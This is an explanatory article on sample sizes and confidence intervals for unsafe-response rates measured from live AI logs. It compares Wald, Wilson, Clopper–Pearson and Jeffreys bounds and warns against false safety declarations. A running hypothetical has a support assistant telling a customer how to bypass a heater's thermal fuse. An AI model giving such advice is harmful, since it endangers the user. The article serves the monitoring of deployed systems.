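# Sample sizes and confidence intervals for safety rates measured from live AI logs

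## What is a safety rate from live logs, and why does it need an interval?

A safety rate is the share of an AI system's interactions with real users that are safe. Operators of chatbots, support assistants and software agents estimate it from live logs to check whether the system still behaves acceptably when requests come from customers rather than testers. Most of the arithmetic is easier with the unsafe rate, which is 100% minus the safety rate, so a safety rate of 99.2% is an unsafe rate of 0.8%. The operator sets a limit on the unsafe rate and checks whether the estimate exceeds it. The result can affect, for example, whether the operator tells customers that the product meets its standard, or whether the system is automatically rolled back to an earlier version.

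Unsafe interactions are rare, at least in a product fit for release. A few hundred logs may contain two, or none, and the next few hundred from the same system may contain five. A single percentage doesn't show this variation. A confidence interval puts a range around the percentage, and the width of the range shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### From a message to a number

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant about a heater that keeps cutting out, and in its fourth reply the assistant tells her how to bypass the thermal fuse. The software logs the exchange. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a common format still in development, provide one identifier for the conversation and another for each response, plus the text of the messages if the operator opts in to storing it. Later a grader, which may be a person, a classifier or another language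 model, reads the text and labels it, possibly incorrectly. The label, here "fail", goes into a separate event linked to the response. Monitoring software then divides the number of failures by the number of graded interactions and shows the result, called the reading, on a dashboard.

In this format the label belongs to a response, so an operator who wants a rate per conversation needs a rule for combining labels. The simplest rule counts a conversation as unsafe if any response in it fails. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), graders labeled only the final assistant turn of each ChatGPT conversation, so the rate is per turn. The heater advice would count there only if the sampled conversation ended on that reply.

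The choice of unit can change the rate a lot. Suppose the assistant handles 7,000 conversations in a week from 2,000 customers, with five replies in each conversation, and 70 replies are unsafe, each to a different customer. The unsafe rate is then 0.2% of replies, 1% of conversations and 3.5% of customers. If the same 70 replies fall in only 20 conversations, the rate per conversation drops to 0.3% while the rate per reply stays at 0.2%. Published figures also vary by unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages, and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of weekly users but 0.03% of messages. Those figures measure how often a topic comes up, not how often replies are unsafe, but the choice of unit affects both kinds of rate in the same way.

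No unit is correct for every purpose. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for describing model behaviour as dependent trajectories of interaction rather than isolated prompt-response pairs. This favours counting conversations rather than turns, because the turns of one conversation share a context and one bad reply makes another more likely. It matters most that the operator fixes the unit in advance, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the numbers has a good chance of finding one that puts the rate under the limit.

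### Which traffic the rate describes

A rate describes the interactions that had a chance of reaching the grader. AWS's *Rule*, a reference page for the online evaluation service in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, lists three settings that determine which interactions these are: the percentage of traces to evaluate, up to five filters on their properties, and a timeout that determines when a session is complete. The timeout can also affect the unit, because a customer who comes back after lunch may count as one session or two. A random 10% sample still represents all the traffic, but with a tenth of the data.

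Filtering logs for the most informative conversations is an efficient way to find problems but a poor way to estimate a safety rate. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview feature that evaluates a curated sample of live traces, with filtering to surface "the most signal-rich interactions". If such a filter picks 100 of the day's 1,000 conversations and catches 8 of the 10 unsafe ones, 8% of the sample is unsafe, compared with 1% of the traffic. A confidence interval can't correct for this bias, because the bias does not shrink as the sample grows. *MATRI* (2026) describes a weekly review of filtered, de-duplicated logs from a maternal-health assistant, which its developers used to discover failures rather than to estimate a single safety rate. Excluding conversations for privacy or technical reasons also limits the traffic a rate can describe. Williams and colleagues left out enterprise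 customers, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, among others, and describe their rates as most representative of the traffic that remained.

### Two readings that settle nothing

For example, a support assistant has 1,000 conversations a day, and at most 1% of them may be unsafe. The grader labels each conversation 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The dashboard shows an exponentially weighted average of these labels. After each conversation, the software multiplies the old average by 0.99 and adds 0.01 times the new label. The 0.01 is the smoothing weight, λ. At this weight, one unsafe conversation raises the average from zero to the 1% limit.

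A little over an hour after launch, the log holds 50 conversations and none is unsafe, so the estimated unsafe rate is 0%. But an assistant exactly at the 1% limit would produce 50 safe conversations in a row about 61% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% would do so about 36% of the time. The clean start is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant meets the limit.

After five hours, 2 of 200 conversations are unsafe, which gives an estimated rate of 1%. A true rate of 0.5% would produce two or more unsafe conversations in 200 about 26% of the time, and a true rate of 2% would produce two or fewer about 24% of the time. The log is therefore about as consistent with a true rate of half the 1% limit as with one of double the limit.

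These percentages depend on the distinction between the true rate, which is the chance that a conversation from this traffic turns out unsafe, and an estimate of it. If the grader sees every conversation and makes no mistakes, yesterday's rate is known exactly. If 8 of yesterday's 1,000 conversations were unsafe, the rate was 0.8% and needs no interval. But the limit applies to the assistant, not to one day's conversations, so yesterday's 0.8% serves as an estimate of the true rate.

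The usual model treats each conversation as the toss of a biased coin, so the number of unsafe conversations out of n follows a binomial distribution with true rate p. This assumes that p is the same for every conversation, that outcomes are independent, that the operator chose n without regard to the results, and that the labels are correct. *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies this model to defective items from a production line. Live traffic violates all of these assumptions to some degree. For example, a model update shifts p, and one wrong help article can make forty conversations unsafe in an afternoon. Such clustering makes the evidence weaker than the binomial calculation implies, so the two readings above are, if anything, less informative than they look.

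The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate. Under the binomial model it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 1%, this is 1.4 percentage points for 50 conversations, 0.7 for 200 and 0.3 for a full day of 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many conversations. An interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate relies on a normal approximation. NIST's criterion for that approximation requires at least 500 items at a limit of 1%, so the samples of 50 and 200 are too small.

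The raw count of conversations, n, can overstate the evidence behind a rate. The effective sample size is the number of independent, equally weighted interactions that would give an estimate with the same variance. It is smaller than n when conversations are related, or when an average gives some of them more weight than others. For the rolling average with λ = 0.01, it levels off at about 199, no matter how many conversations are logged. The 2-in-200 example is therefore close to the best evidence this dashboard can provide.

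### What the interval means

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. To declare the unsafe rate below the limit, an operator needs only the upper bound of a one-sided interval. If 0 of 50 conversations are unsafe, the upper bound is 5.8%, because a true rate of 5.8% would still produce 50 safe conversations 5% of the time. If 2 of 200 are unsafe, the upper bound is 3.1%.

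The 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate over many uses, if all of its assumptions hold. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 3.1%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misinterpretations, lists this error and a related one, which is to treat the interval as a prediction of where the next estimate will fall. For two independent samples of equal precision, the chance that the first 95% interval contains the second estimate is 83%. On a dashboard, about one new estimate in six will therefore fall outside the previous interval even if the assistant hasn't changed.

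People often misinterpret confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misinterpretations in every group, including people with substantial statistical education. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* advises against interpreting a single computed interval unless another theory of inference justifies doing so.

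Jerzy Neyman introduced the confidence interval in 1934 and, as Lytsy and colleagues recount, meant it to guide behaviour over the long run, not reasoning about one particular case. It therefore suits an operator who runs the same check repeatedly better than a scientist with one experiment. Suppose the operator checks a fresh batch of logs once a week and declares the rate "below the limit" only when the upper bound is under 1%. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the operator will make that false declaration in at most 5% of weeks over the long run, as long as the statistical model holds.

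### What official guidance offers

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools as a prominent gap. Operators may therefore have no agreed standard for which bound to use or how many conversations to grade. The survey, by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was published in March 2026. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants by the paper's count. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

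The document gives little statistical guidance and recommends no sample size or confidence level. Attendees wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, but the document gives no values for them. It also leaves open how often to monitor, and one attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another called the recording of uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". These omissions are reasonable because Rao and colleagues set out to record problems, not solve them. Their near-verbatim workshop notes are evidence of what practitioners feel they lack, but don't prove that no suitable methods exist. They also pass on a suggestion from the literature that useful methods may be found in research "that is simply framed differently".

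Groundwater regulation is a good example of how to compare uncertain measurements with a fixed standard. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Unified Guidance* (2009) uses opposite ends of the interval for opposite claims. The lower limit must be above the standard to show that a well violates it, and the upper limit must be below the standard to show that a clean-up has worked. An interval that contains the standard shows neither. In one example, the standard for a pesticide is 7 parts per billion, and a well with four samples averages 4.52. The lower limit is 2.05, so the samples don't show a violation. The same formula gives an upper limit of 6.99, so a claim that the well is clean would pass by only 0.01 parts per billion, even though the average is well below the standard.

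### Reporting, declaring and acting

The same logic applies to an unsafe rate, where operators tend to treat three decisions as one. Reporting the rate requires the least, since an operator can publish any reading, even 0 in 50, as long as it includes the count, the unit, the share of traffic and the interval. Declaring the rate below the limit requires an upper bound under 1%, because the burden of proof is on the operator. Acting because the rate is above the limit requires, by the same standard of proof, a lower bound over 1%. An operator may reasonably act on less evidence, since a needless rollback can do far less harm than a week of dangerous advice about heaters, but choosing to act does not show that the assistant has crossed the limit.

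Failing to show that a rate exceeds a limit does not show that it is within the limit. In NIST's worked example, 26 of 200 silicon wafers (13%) are defective, against a historical rate of at most 10%. The difference is not statistically significant, and the page rightly says that the new process may be worse but that "more evidence would be needed". A few lines earlier, however, it wrongly describes the hypothesis of no degradation as "validated" by a result of this kind. Finding 26 defective wafers in 200 does not show that the process still meets the 10% limit, and it is easy to make the same mistake when reading a dashboard.

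The table gives one-sided 95% bounds for some counts in the running example, from the exact binomial calculation.

| Unsafe conversations | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Position against the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 50 | 0% | 0% | 5.8% | Unsettled |
| 0 in 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | Unsettled |
| 2 in 200 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 3.1% | Unsettled |
| 6 in 200 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 5.8% | Above |

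A sample of 200 conversations is too small to show that the unsafe rate is below 1%, because the upper bound is 1.5% even if none of them are unsafe. Showing that the rate is above 1% takes at least six unsafe conversations. Five, a measured rate of 2.5%, are not quite enough, because an assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce at least five in 5.2% of such samples.

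## Which confidence interval works when unsafe interactions are rare?

The textbook formula for a confidence interval fails when unsafe interactions are rare, usually by making the evidence look stronger than it is. The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals handle rare events much better, but their guarantees differ, so the choice between them can determine whether an operator may declare the unsafe rate below the limit.

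### Four formulas

If x of n graded conversations are unsafe, the estimated unsafe rate is p̂ = x/n. In the formulas below, z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

The textbook formula is the normal-approximation or Wald interval:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

In a large sample, the estimate is roughly normally distributed around the true rate, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The standard error depends on the unknown true rate, so the formula uses the estimate instead. This substitution causes most of the error when events are rare. If 0 of 50 conversations are unsafe, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If 2 of 200 are unsafe, the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, even though a rate can't be negative.

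E. B. Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but avoids the substitution. For each candidate rate p, it uses the standard error that p itself would imply, and it keeps p if the estimate lies within z of those standard errors. The condition (p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n is quadratic in p, and solving it gives the two ends:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

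The 95% Wilson interval is centred on the unsafe rate you would get after adding about 1.9 unsafe and 1.9 safe conversations to the log. Its width is never zero, and its lower end is never below zero. When the log has no unsafe conversations, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), where n is the number of conversations and z is 1.96. This gives 7.1% for 0 in 50. For 2 unsafe conversations in 200, the interval is 0.3% to 3.6%.

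The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly. If x of n sampled conversations are unsafe, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which the probability of seeing x or fewer would be 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the probability of seeing x or more would be 2.5%. A one-sided bound puts the full 5% at one end, as in the 5.8% and 3.1% upper bounds given earlier for the two readings. Software usually computes these limits as quantiles of a beta distribution. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the 95th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

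The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian in origin and starts from a prior, a distribution that represents what is known about the rate before the data arrive. The prior here is Beta(½, ½). Adding the counts gives the posterior distribution Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), and the interval is what remains after cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, set the lower end to zero when x is zero. They also show that the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval and closely matches a version of Clopper–Pearson that counts only half the probability of the observed result.

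| Method | 0 in 50, two-sided | 0 in 50, upper bound | 2 in 200, two-sided | 2 in 200, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0% | −0.4% to 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 5.8% | 0.1% to 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 4.9% | 3.8% | 0.2% to 3.2% | 2.7% |

In this case, only the Wald interval would let the operator declare anything. A little over an hour after launch, it would put the unsafe rate below 1% with no uncertainty.

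### The rule of three

When the log contains no unsafe conversations, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound needs no software. It is the rate p that solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. For 50 conversations with no unsafe interactions, the rule gives 6%, close to the exact 5.8%. For 200, it gives 1.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, for samples of more than 30, as a reminder of how high the true complication rate could be even when no complications have been observed.

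Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that Clopper–Pearson is the only popular non-Bayesian method that gives the 3 in the rule of three. For large n, the one-sided Wilson bound at zero events is about 2.7/n and the Jeffreys bound is about 1.9/n. The Wald bound is zero at any sample size.

Tuyl and colleagues also warn against reading the rule as a forecast that a future sample will contain at most three events. The rule bounds the true rate, but the rate in the next sample can be higher or lower than the true rate. If an assistant's true rate is 3/n, its next n conversations will include more than three unsafe ones about 35% of the time.

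### Why coverage jumps about

A longer log doesn't always make the Wald interval more reliable. Brown and colleagues computed its coverage directly and found that at a true rate of 0.5%, which is realistic for a safety monitor, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval climbs slowly to 94.5% at n = 591, then drops to 79.2% at n = 592.

This happens because the number of unsafe conversations must be a whole number. Each possible count produces one interval, which either contains the true rate or misses it. With one unsafe conversation in 591, the upper end of the Wald interval is 0.5006%, which just includes a true rate of 0.5%. With one in 592, it is 0.4997%, which just excludes it. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% produces exactly one unsafe conversation in about 15% of samples of this size, so the intervals from all of those samples stop containing the true rate at once. Coverage then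 recovers as n grows, until the interval for another count stops containing the true rate. Coverage is 94.8% at n = 953 but 85.2% at n = 954. Even at n = 1,876, it falls to 89.8%.

Coverage also jumps when n stays fixed and the true rate changes slightly. With 100 observations, Brown and colleagues found coverage of 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. An operator can't choose n to avoid these drops, because they also depend on the true rate, which the operator is trying to estimate.

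The usual textbook rules for when to use the Wald interval offer limited protection. Several books allow it when the expected number of events is at least 5, and NIST's minimum of 500 items at a limit of 1% has the same basis. Brown and colleagues proved that under this condition the worst-case coverage in large samples is at most 87.5%. Requiring 10 expected events raises that maximum only to 92.6%.

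Suppose the support assistant's true unsafe rate is exactly 1%. A nominal 95% Wald interval covers that rate about 39% of the time with 50 conversations, 87% with 200 and 93% with 1,000. At the two smaller sample sizes, most misses happen when the log contains no unsafe conversations, because the interval then has zero width. With 200 conversations, the Wilson interval covers the true rate 94.8% of the time, and the Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals both cover it 98.4% of the time.

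Coverage oscillates for the better methods too. Brown and colleagues note that no method can avoid this without deliberately adding randomness to the interval, though some have smaller swings. The Wilson interval's worst dip is at a true rate of about 0.18/n, where its coverage falls to roughly 84% in large samples. With 200 conversations, that rate is about 0.09%. Most logs then contain no unsafe conversations, and the interval includes the true rate. But about one log in six contains an unsafe conversation, which puts the interval's lower end above the true rate. This dip could make a very safe assistant look slightly worse than it is, but it can't lead to a false declaration that the rate is below the limit.

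### Evidence from language-model evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) applied this older statistical argument to AI in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. They argued against putting Wald-type error bars on small benchmarks, some with only tens of questions.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations so that they would know the true success rate. In each experiment they drew 100 true rates and generated 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate, and repeated this with five random seeds. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to see how much the estimate varies, also contained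 it less than 95% of the time. If a log contains 50 conversations and all are safe, every resample is all safe too, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to 95%, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

The simulated coverage of 92.5%, instead of 95%, understates the problem for safety monitoring because the simulation drew its true rates evenly between 0% and 100%. Only about two in every 100 would fall below 2%, where a tolerable unsafe rate has to be. At a true rate of 1%, direct calculation gives the Wald interval a coverage of about 63% with 100 conversations. The paper's title, which advises against the method for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", could also mislead an operator, given the 79.2% coverage at n = 592. Bowyer and colleagues say they chose the wording to avoid implying a fixed threshold,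 and that whether a sample is large enough depends heavily on context.

Some recent safety papers already use the Wilson interval. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how four models respond to a distressed, injured user through voice, text and a programming interface, with 30 responses per model and condition. Through the programming interface, no model asked whether the user was safe. The Wilson interval for each of these 0-in-30 results is 0% to 11.4%. The paper uses Wilson partly because normal-approximation intervals would have zero width here, but its main text calls the behaviour "categorically absent", which is stronger than the interval allows. A model that asks the question in 10% of conversations would still have about a 4% chance of never asking it in 30 responses.

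*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) reports Wilson intervals for 1,250 pairs of prompts and responses with human safety labels. The response was more harmful than the prompt in 40 pairs, a rate of 3.20% with an interval of 2.36% to 4.33%. The Wald interval would be 2.2% to 4.2%, so the choice of method hardly matters with 40 events. It matters more for the seven responses that reached the highest severity, a rate of 0.56%. The one-sided upper bound for that rate is 0.91% by Wald, 1.03% by Wilson and 1.05% by Clopper–Pearson.

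Hu and colleagues wrote their prompts to cover different kinds and degrees of harm, so these rates don't estimate how often unsafe conversations occur in live traffic. But the same counts could easily appear in a log. An operator with a 1% limit who found 7 unsafe conversations in 1,250 would conclude that the true rate was below the limit using the Wald bound, but could not conclude this using either of the other two. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the Wald bound would lead to this false conclusion in about 7% of such samples, instead of the nominal 5%.

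### Guaranteed or average coverage

Few statisticians now defend the Wald interval for this purpose, but they still disagree about whether a 95% interval should contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, or about 95% of the time when averaged over possible rates.

Clopper–Pearson meets the stricter standard, but critics object that its coverage is higher than needed. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is better than "exact" for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, found that exact intervals such as Clopper–Pearson tend to cover the true rate more often than stated and Wald intervals less often, while Wilson's coverage stays close to the stated level even in very small samples. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage. In a white paper from the software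 company Minitab, average coverage with 50 observations and true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% was 90.1% for Wald and 96.9% for Clopper–Pearson. Extra coverage requires wider intervals or more data, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the added width and the added sample size.

Defenders of guaranteed coverage replied in comments published with the article by Brown and colleagues. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is a smaller fault than too little. They also disputed how much the guarantee widens the intervals. Two refined methods keep the guarantee but are less conservative than Clopper–Pearson, and with 25 observations they gave shorter intervals than Wilson's at true rates below 10%.

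In their rejoinder, Brown and colleagues answered that statistical models are only approximately true, so a guarantee derived from one is also approximate. They see little reason to accept intervals up to 8% or 10% longer on average to protect it. This objection is serious for live logs, where conversations are related and graders make mistakes. But it supports the average-coverage methods less than it may seem to, because they rely on the same binomial model. Related conversations also reduce their coverage, which is lower to begin with. Clopper–Pearson's extra coverage isn't reliable protection against these problems, because it comes from the whole-number effect and shrinks as the counts grow.

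A declaration depends on how often an assistant at or above the limit would pass. That is determined by one end of the interval at one rate, not by average coverage over all possible rates. A two-sided interval can have good overall coverage even if it misses too often on one side, because it misses too rarely on the other. In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009), Liu and Kott tested one-sided bounds with samples of 30. Clopper–Pearson coverage never fell below 95%. For upper bounds on low rates, Wilson tended to cover too much, though by less than Clopper–Pearson, while Jeffreys coverage had large dips near zero. Two methods designed to correct for the skewness of rare counts did well almost everywhere, but their coverage fell to 88% and 90.1% at worst.

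The dip in the Jeffreys interval's coverage matters at the 1% limit. After 200 clean conversations, the Jeffreys upper bound is 0.95%, so the operator could declare the rate below 1%. But if the true rate were exactly 1%, 200 conversations would all be clean 13.4% of the time, so an operator who always declared on this evidence would be wrong more than twice as often as the stated 5%. The Wilson upper bound is 0.99% after 270 clean conversations, which would occur 6.6% of the time at a true rate of 1%, much closer to the stated 5%. The Clopper–Pearson upper bounds after 200 and 270 clean conversations are 1.5% and 1.1%, so neither supports a declaration.

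When a log contains no unsafe conversations, Clopper–Pearson's upper bound is the smallest that keeps the 95% coverage guarantee. With any smaller bound, some true rate above it would still produce a clean log more than 5% of the time, and the bound would miss that rate each time. The criticism that Clopper–Pearson is needlessly wide therefore has little force here. Once a few unsafe conversations have occurred, keeping the guarantee raises the upper bound only slightly, from Wilson's 3.0% to 3.1% for 2 in 200.

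### What a prior does at zero events

The Jeffreys interval can give a lower bound because its prior contributes information. A Beta(a, b) prior acts like a log of a + b earlier conversations, of which a were unsafe. The Jeffreys prior adds only half an unsafe conversation and half a safe one, which makes almost no difference when the real log contains many unsafe conversations. When the log contains n conversations and none are unsafe, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n), so its first parameter comes entirely from the prior.

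Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed that even priors chosen to have little influence can largely determine the upper limit on a rate when no events have been observed. Their example is a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. They tried Beta(a, a) priors, a family that includes the common choices for expressing ignorance. Increasing a from near 0 to 1 raised the 95% upper limit on the reaction rate from almost 0% to 1.8%.

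Winkler and colleagues conclude that the analyst should use a prior that reflects real knowledge. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they centred the prior there and gave a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%. The upper value after the 167 patients was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. They call this being candid instead of conservative, and they give an example of a conservative bound misleading people. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the average of their posterior distribution gave 5.3%, so the conservative bound made the illness look less likely.

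This is a strong argument against using an upper bound as the best estimate in further calculations, but a weaker one for using an informative prior in a declaration. Suppose the operator's pre-release tests suggest a prior of Beta(1, 299), equivalent to one unsafe conversation in 300. The 95% upper value of that prior is already just under 1%, so the operator could declare success before collecting any live data. Fifty clean conversations would lower it to about 0.9%, but most of the evidence would still come from tests whose prompts may not resemble live traffic. An operator can reasonably use such a prior for internal decisions if the people making them accept its assumptions. A customer or regulator has less reason to accept a prior that the operator chose.

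### Display and declaration

For a display, the two-sided Wilson interval is the best default. It is a single formula, gives sensible results when no unsafe interactions are observed, and has average coverage close to the nominal level. Jeffreys is a reasonable alternative for a team comfortable with Bayesian methods. Brown and colleagues recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, a simpler approximation to Wilson, for samples above 40, mainly because it is easy to present. It suits rare events less well, since at 0 in 50 it runs from −1.4% to 8.5%. It also saves an operator very little work, because Bowyer and colleagues note that the standard Python library SciPy includes both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson.

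To declare that the unsafe rate is below the limit, the operator should use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound. Under the binomial model, it is the only one of the four methods whose coverage is at least 95% at every true rate. The operator needs to choose the method before seeing the data, for the same reason that they need to choose the unit of interaction beforehand. The guarantee applies only to a single check of a fixed number of equally weighted conversations, so it doesn't carry over to a rolling average or to a bound checked after every conversation.

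Using both methods can make the dashboard look contradictory. After 350 clean conversations, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.9%, which supports a declaration, while the two-sided Wilson interval still extends to 1.1%. Most of the gap is because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end. Showing the Clopper–Pearson bound on a separate line, labelled as the figure that determines the declaration, can avoid the confusion.

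## How many interactions are needed before a safety rate can be declared?

The number depends on whether the operator wants to show that the unsafe rate is below a limit or to measure the rate itself. If the support assistant's first 299 conversations are all safe, the operator can declare its unsafe rate below 1%. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% will usually fail that test, and needs about 2,000 conversations for a good chance of passing one that allows some unsafe conversations. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500. At 1,000 conversations a day, collecting these samples takes about seven hours, two days and nine and a half days, respectively. These figures assume that conversations are independent and that the grader checks every one without mistakes.

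### Declaring from a clean log

The equation behind the rule of three also gives the sample size. The operator puts the limit, p0, in place of the upper bound and solves for n, the number of clean conversations. At 95% confidence:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p0)

This gives 299 conversations for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as long to establish, so the support assistant would need a month without a failure to justify declaring a limit of 0.01%.

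The number of interactions needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing policies trained by reinforcement learning, uses 90% confidence and a 5% limit on the failure rate, which requires about 45 episodes without a failure. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report on how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their reliability, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. With a 1% limit, an assistant needs 69 conversations without a failure at 50% confidence, 230 at 90% and 459 at 99%. A test of 69 conversations is easy to run, but an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass it half the time.

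A single unsafe conversation ruins a plan that requires a clean log, so the operator may prefer to allow for a few. If the plan allows up to k, the sample must be large enough that an assistant at the limit would produce k or fewer at most 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) p0^i (1 − p0)^(n − i) ≤ 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n conversations are unsafe. The smallest n that satisfies this is also the smallest at which the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound falls below the limit. At a 1% limit, this n is 473 for one unsafe conversation, 628 for two and 773 for three. Three in 773 is an observed rate of only 0.39%. The number of conversations the operator needs grows quickly as the observed rate approaches the limit.

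The operator has to choose k, the number of unsafe conversations allowed, before seeing the log. Suppose the operator plans to require 299 conversations with none unsafe, finds one unsafe, and extends the sample to 473. The assistant then has two chances to pass, and an assistant with a true unsafe rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of the two sample sizes 7.6% of the time. Further extensions to 628 and 773 conversations raise this to almost 11%.

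Safety benchmarks are often too small for the rates people want to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines "false certification" as a test in which a model that sometimes produces harmful outputs produces none. With StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, a model with a true rate of 0.1% would be falsely certified 73.1% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest suite in the review has 2,100. A clean result on all 2,100 gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the true rate.

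A published 0% is even harder to interpret without a count, since 4 unsafe conversations in 1,000 also round to 0%. Even a published count may not be the n in these formulas, which is a number of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives examples from developers' own reports. Anthropic's denominator was a number of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a task as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded.

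### Measuring the rate

A declaration only has to rule out rates at or above the limit. An operator who wants to publish the rate itself, or compare it with last quarter's, needs a narrow interval around the estimate. Suppose the 95% interval should extend no more than a fraction δ of the rate on either side. In a large sample, the normal approximation gives:

1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) = δp, so n = (1.96/δ)² × (1 − p)/p

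For δ = 0.2, the first factor is about 96, so the sample size is close to 96/p. That is about 9,500 conversations at a rate of 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%. The support assistant would take more than three months to handle 96,000 conversations.

The expected number of unsafe conversations is np, which is about 96 in both cases. Relative precision depends almost entirely on this count. With ten unsafe conversations in 10,000, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, so the upper limit is nearly four times the lower. Narrowing the margin to 10% of the rate takes about 384 unsafe conversations.

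Kalra and Paddock apply the same requirement of 96 events to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If self-driving cars had the same rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance. Measuring a safer car's rate to the same precision would take longer, because deaths would be rarer.

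An absolute margin is easier to reach. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on test sizes for AI systems, starts from the half-width d of the interval. For rare failures, the required number of test cases is about 1.96²p/d², where p is the expected failure rate. If the operator expects a true rate of 0.5% and chooses a margin of 0.5 percentage points, so that the interval should just reach the 1% limit, the test takes about 770 conversations. But the estimate will be above 0.5% about half the time, and the interval will then cross the limit.

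### A good chance of passing

An assistant well within the limit can still fail the test. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance of seeing no unsafe conversations in 299 is 0.995^299, or 22%. Even at 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, the chance is only 74%.

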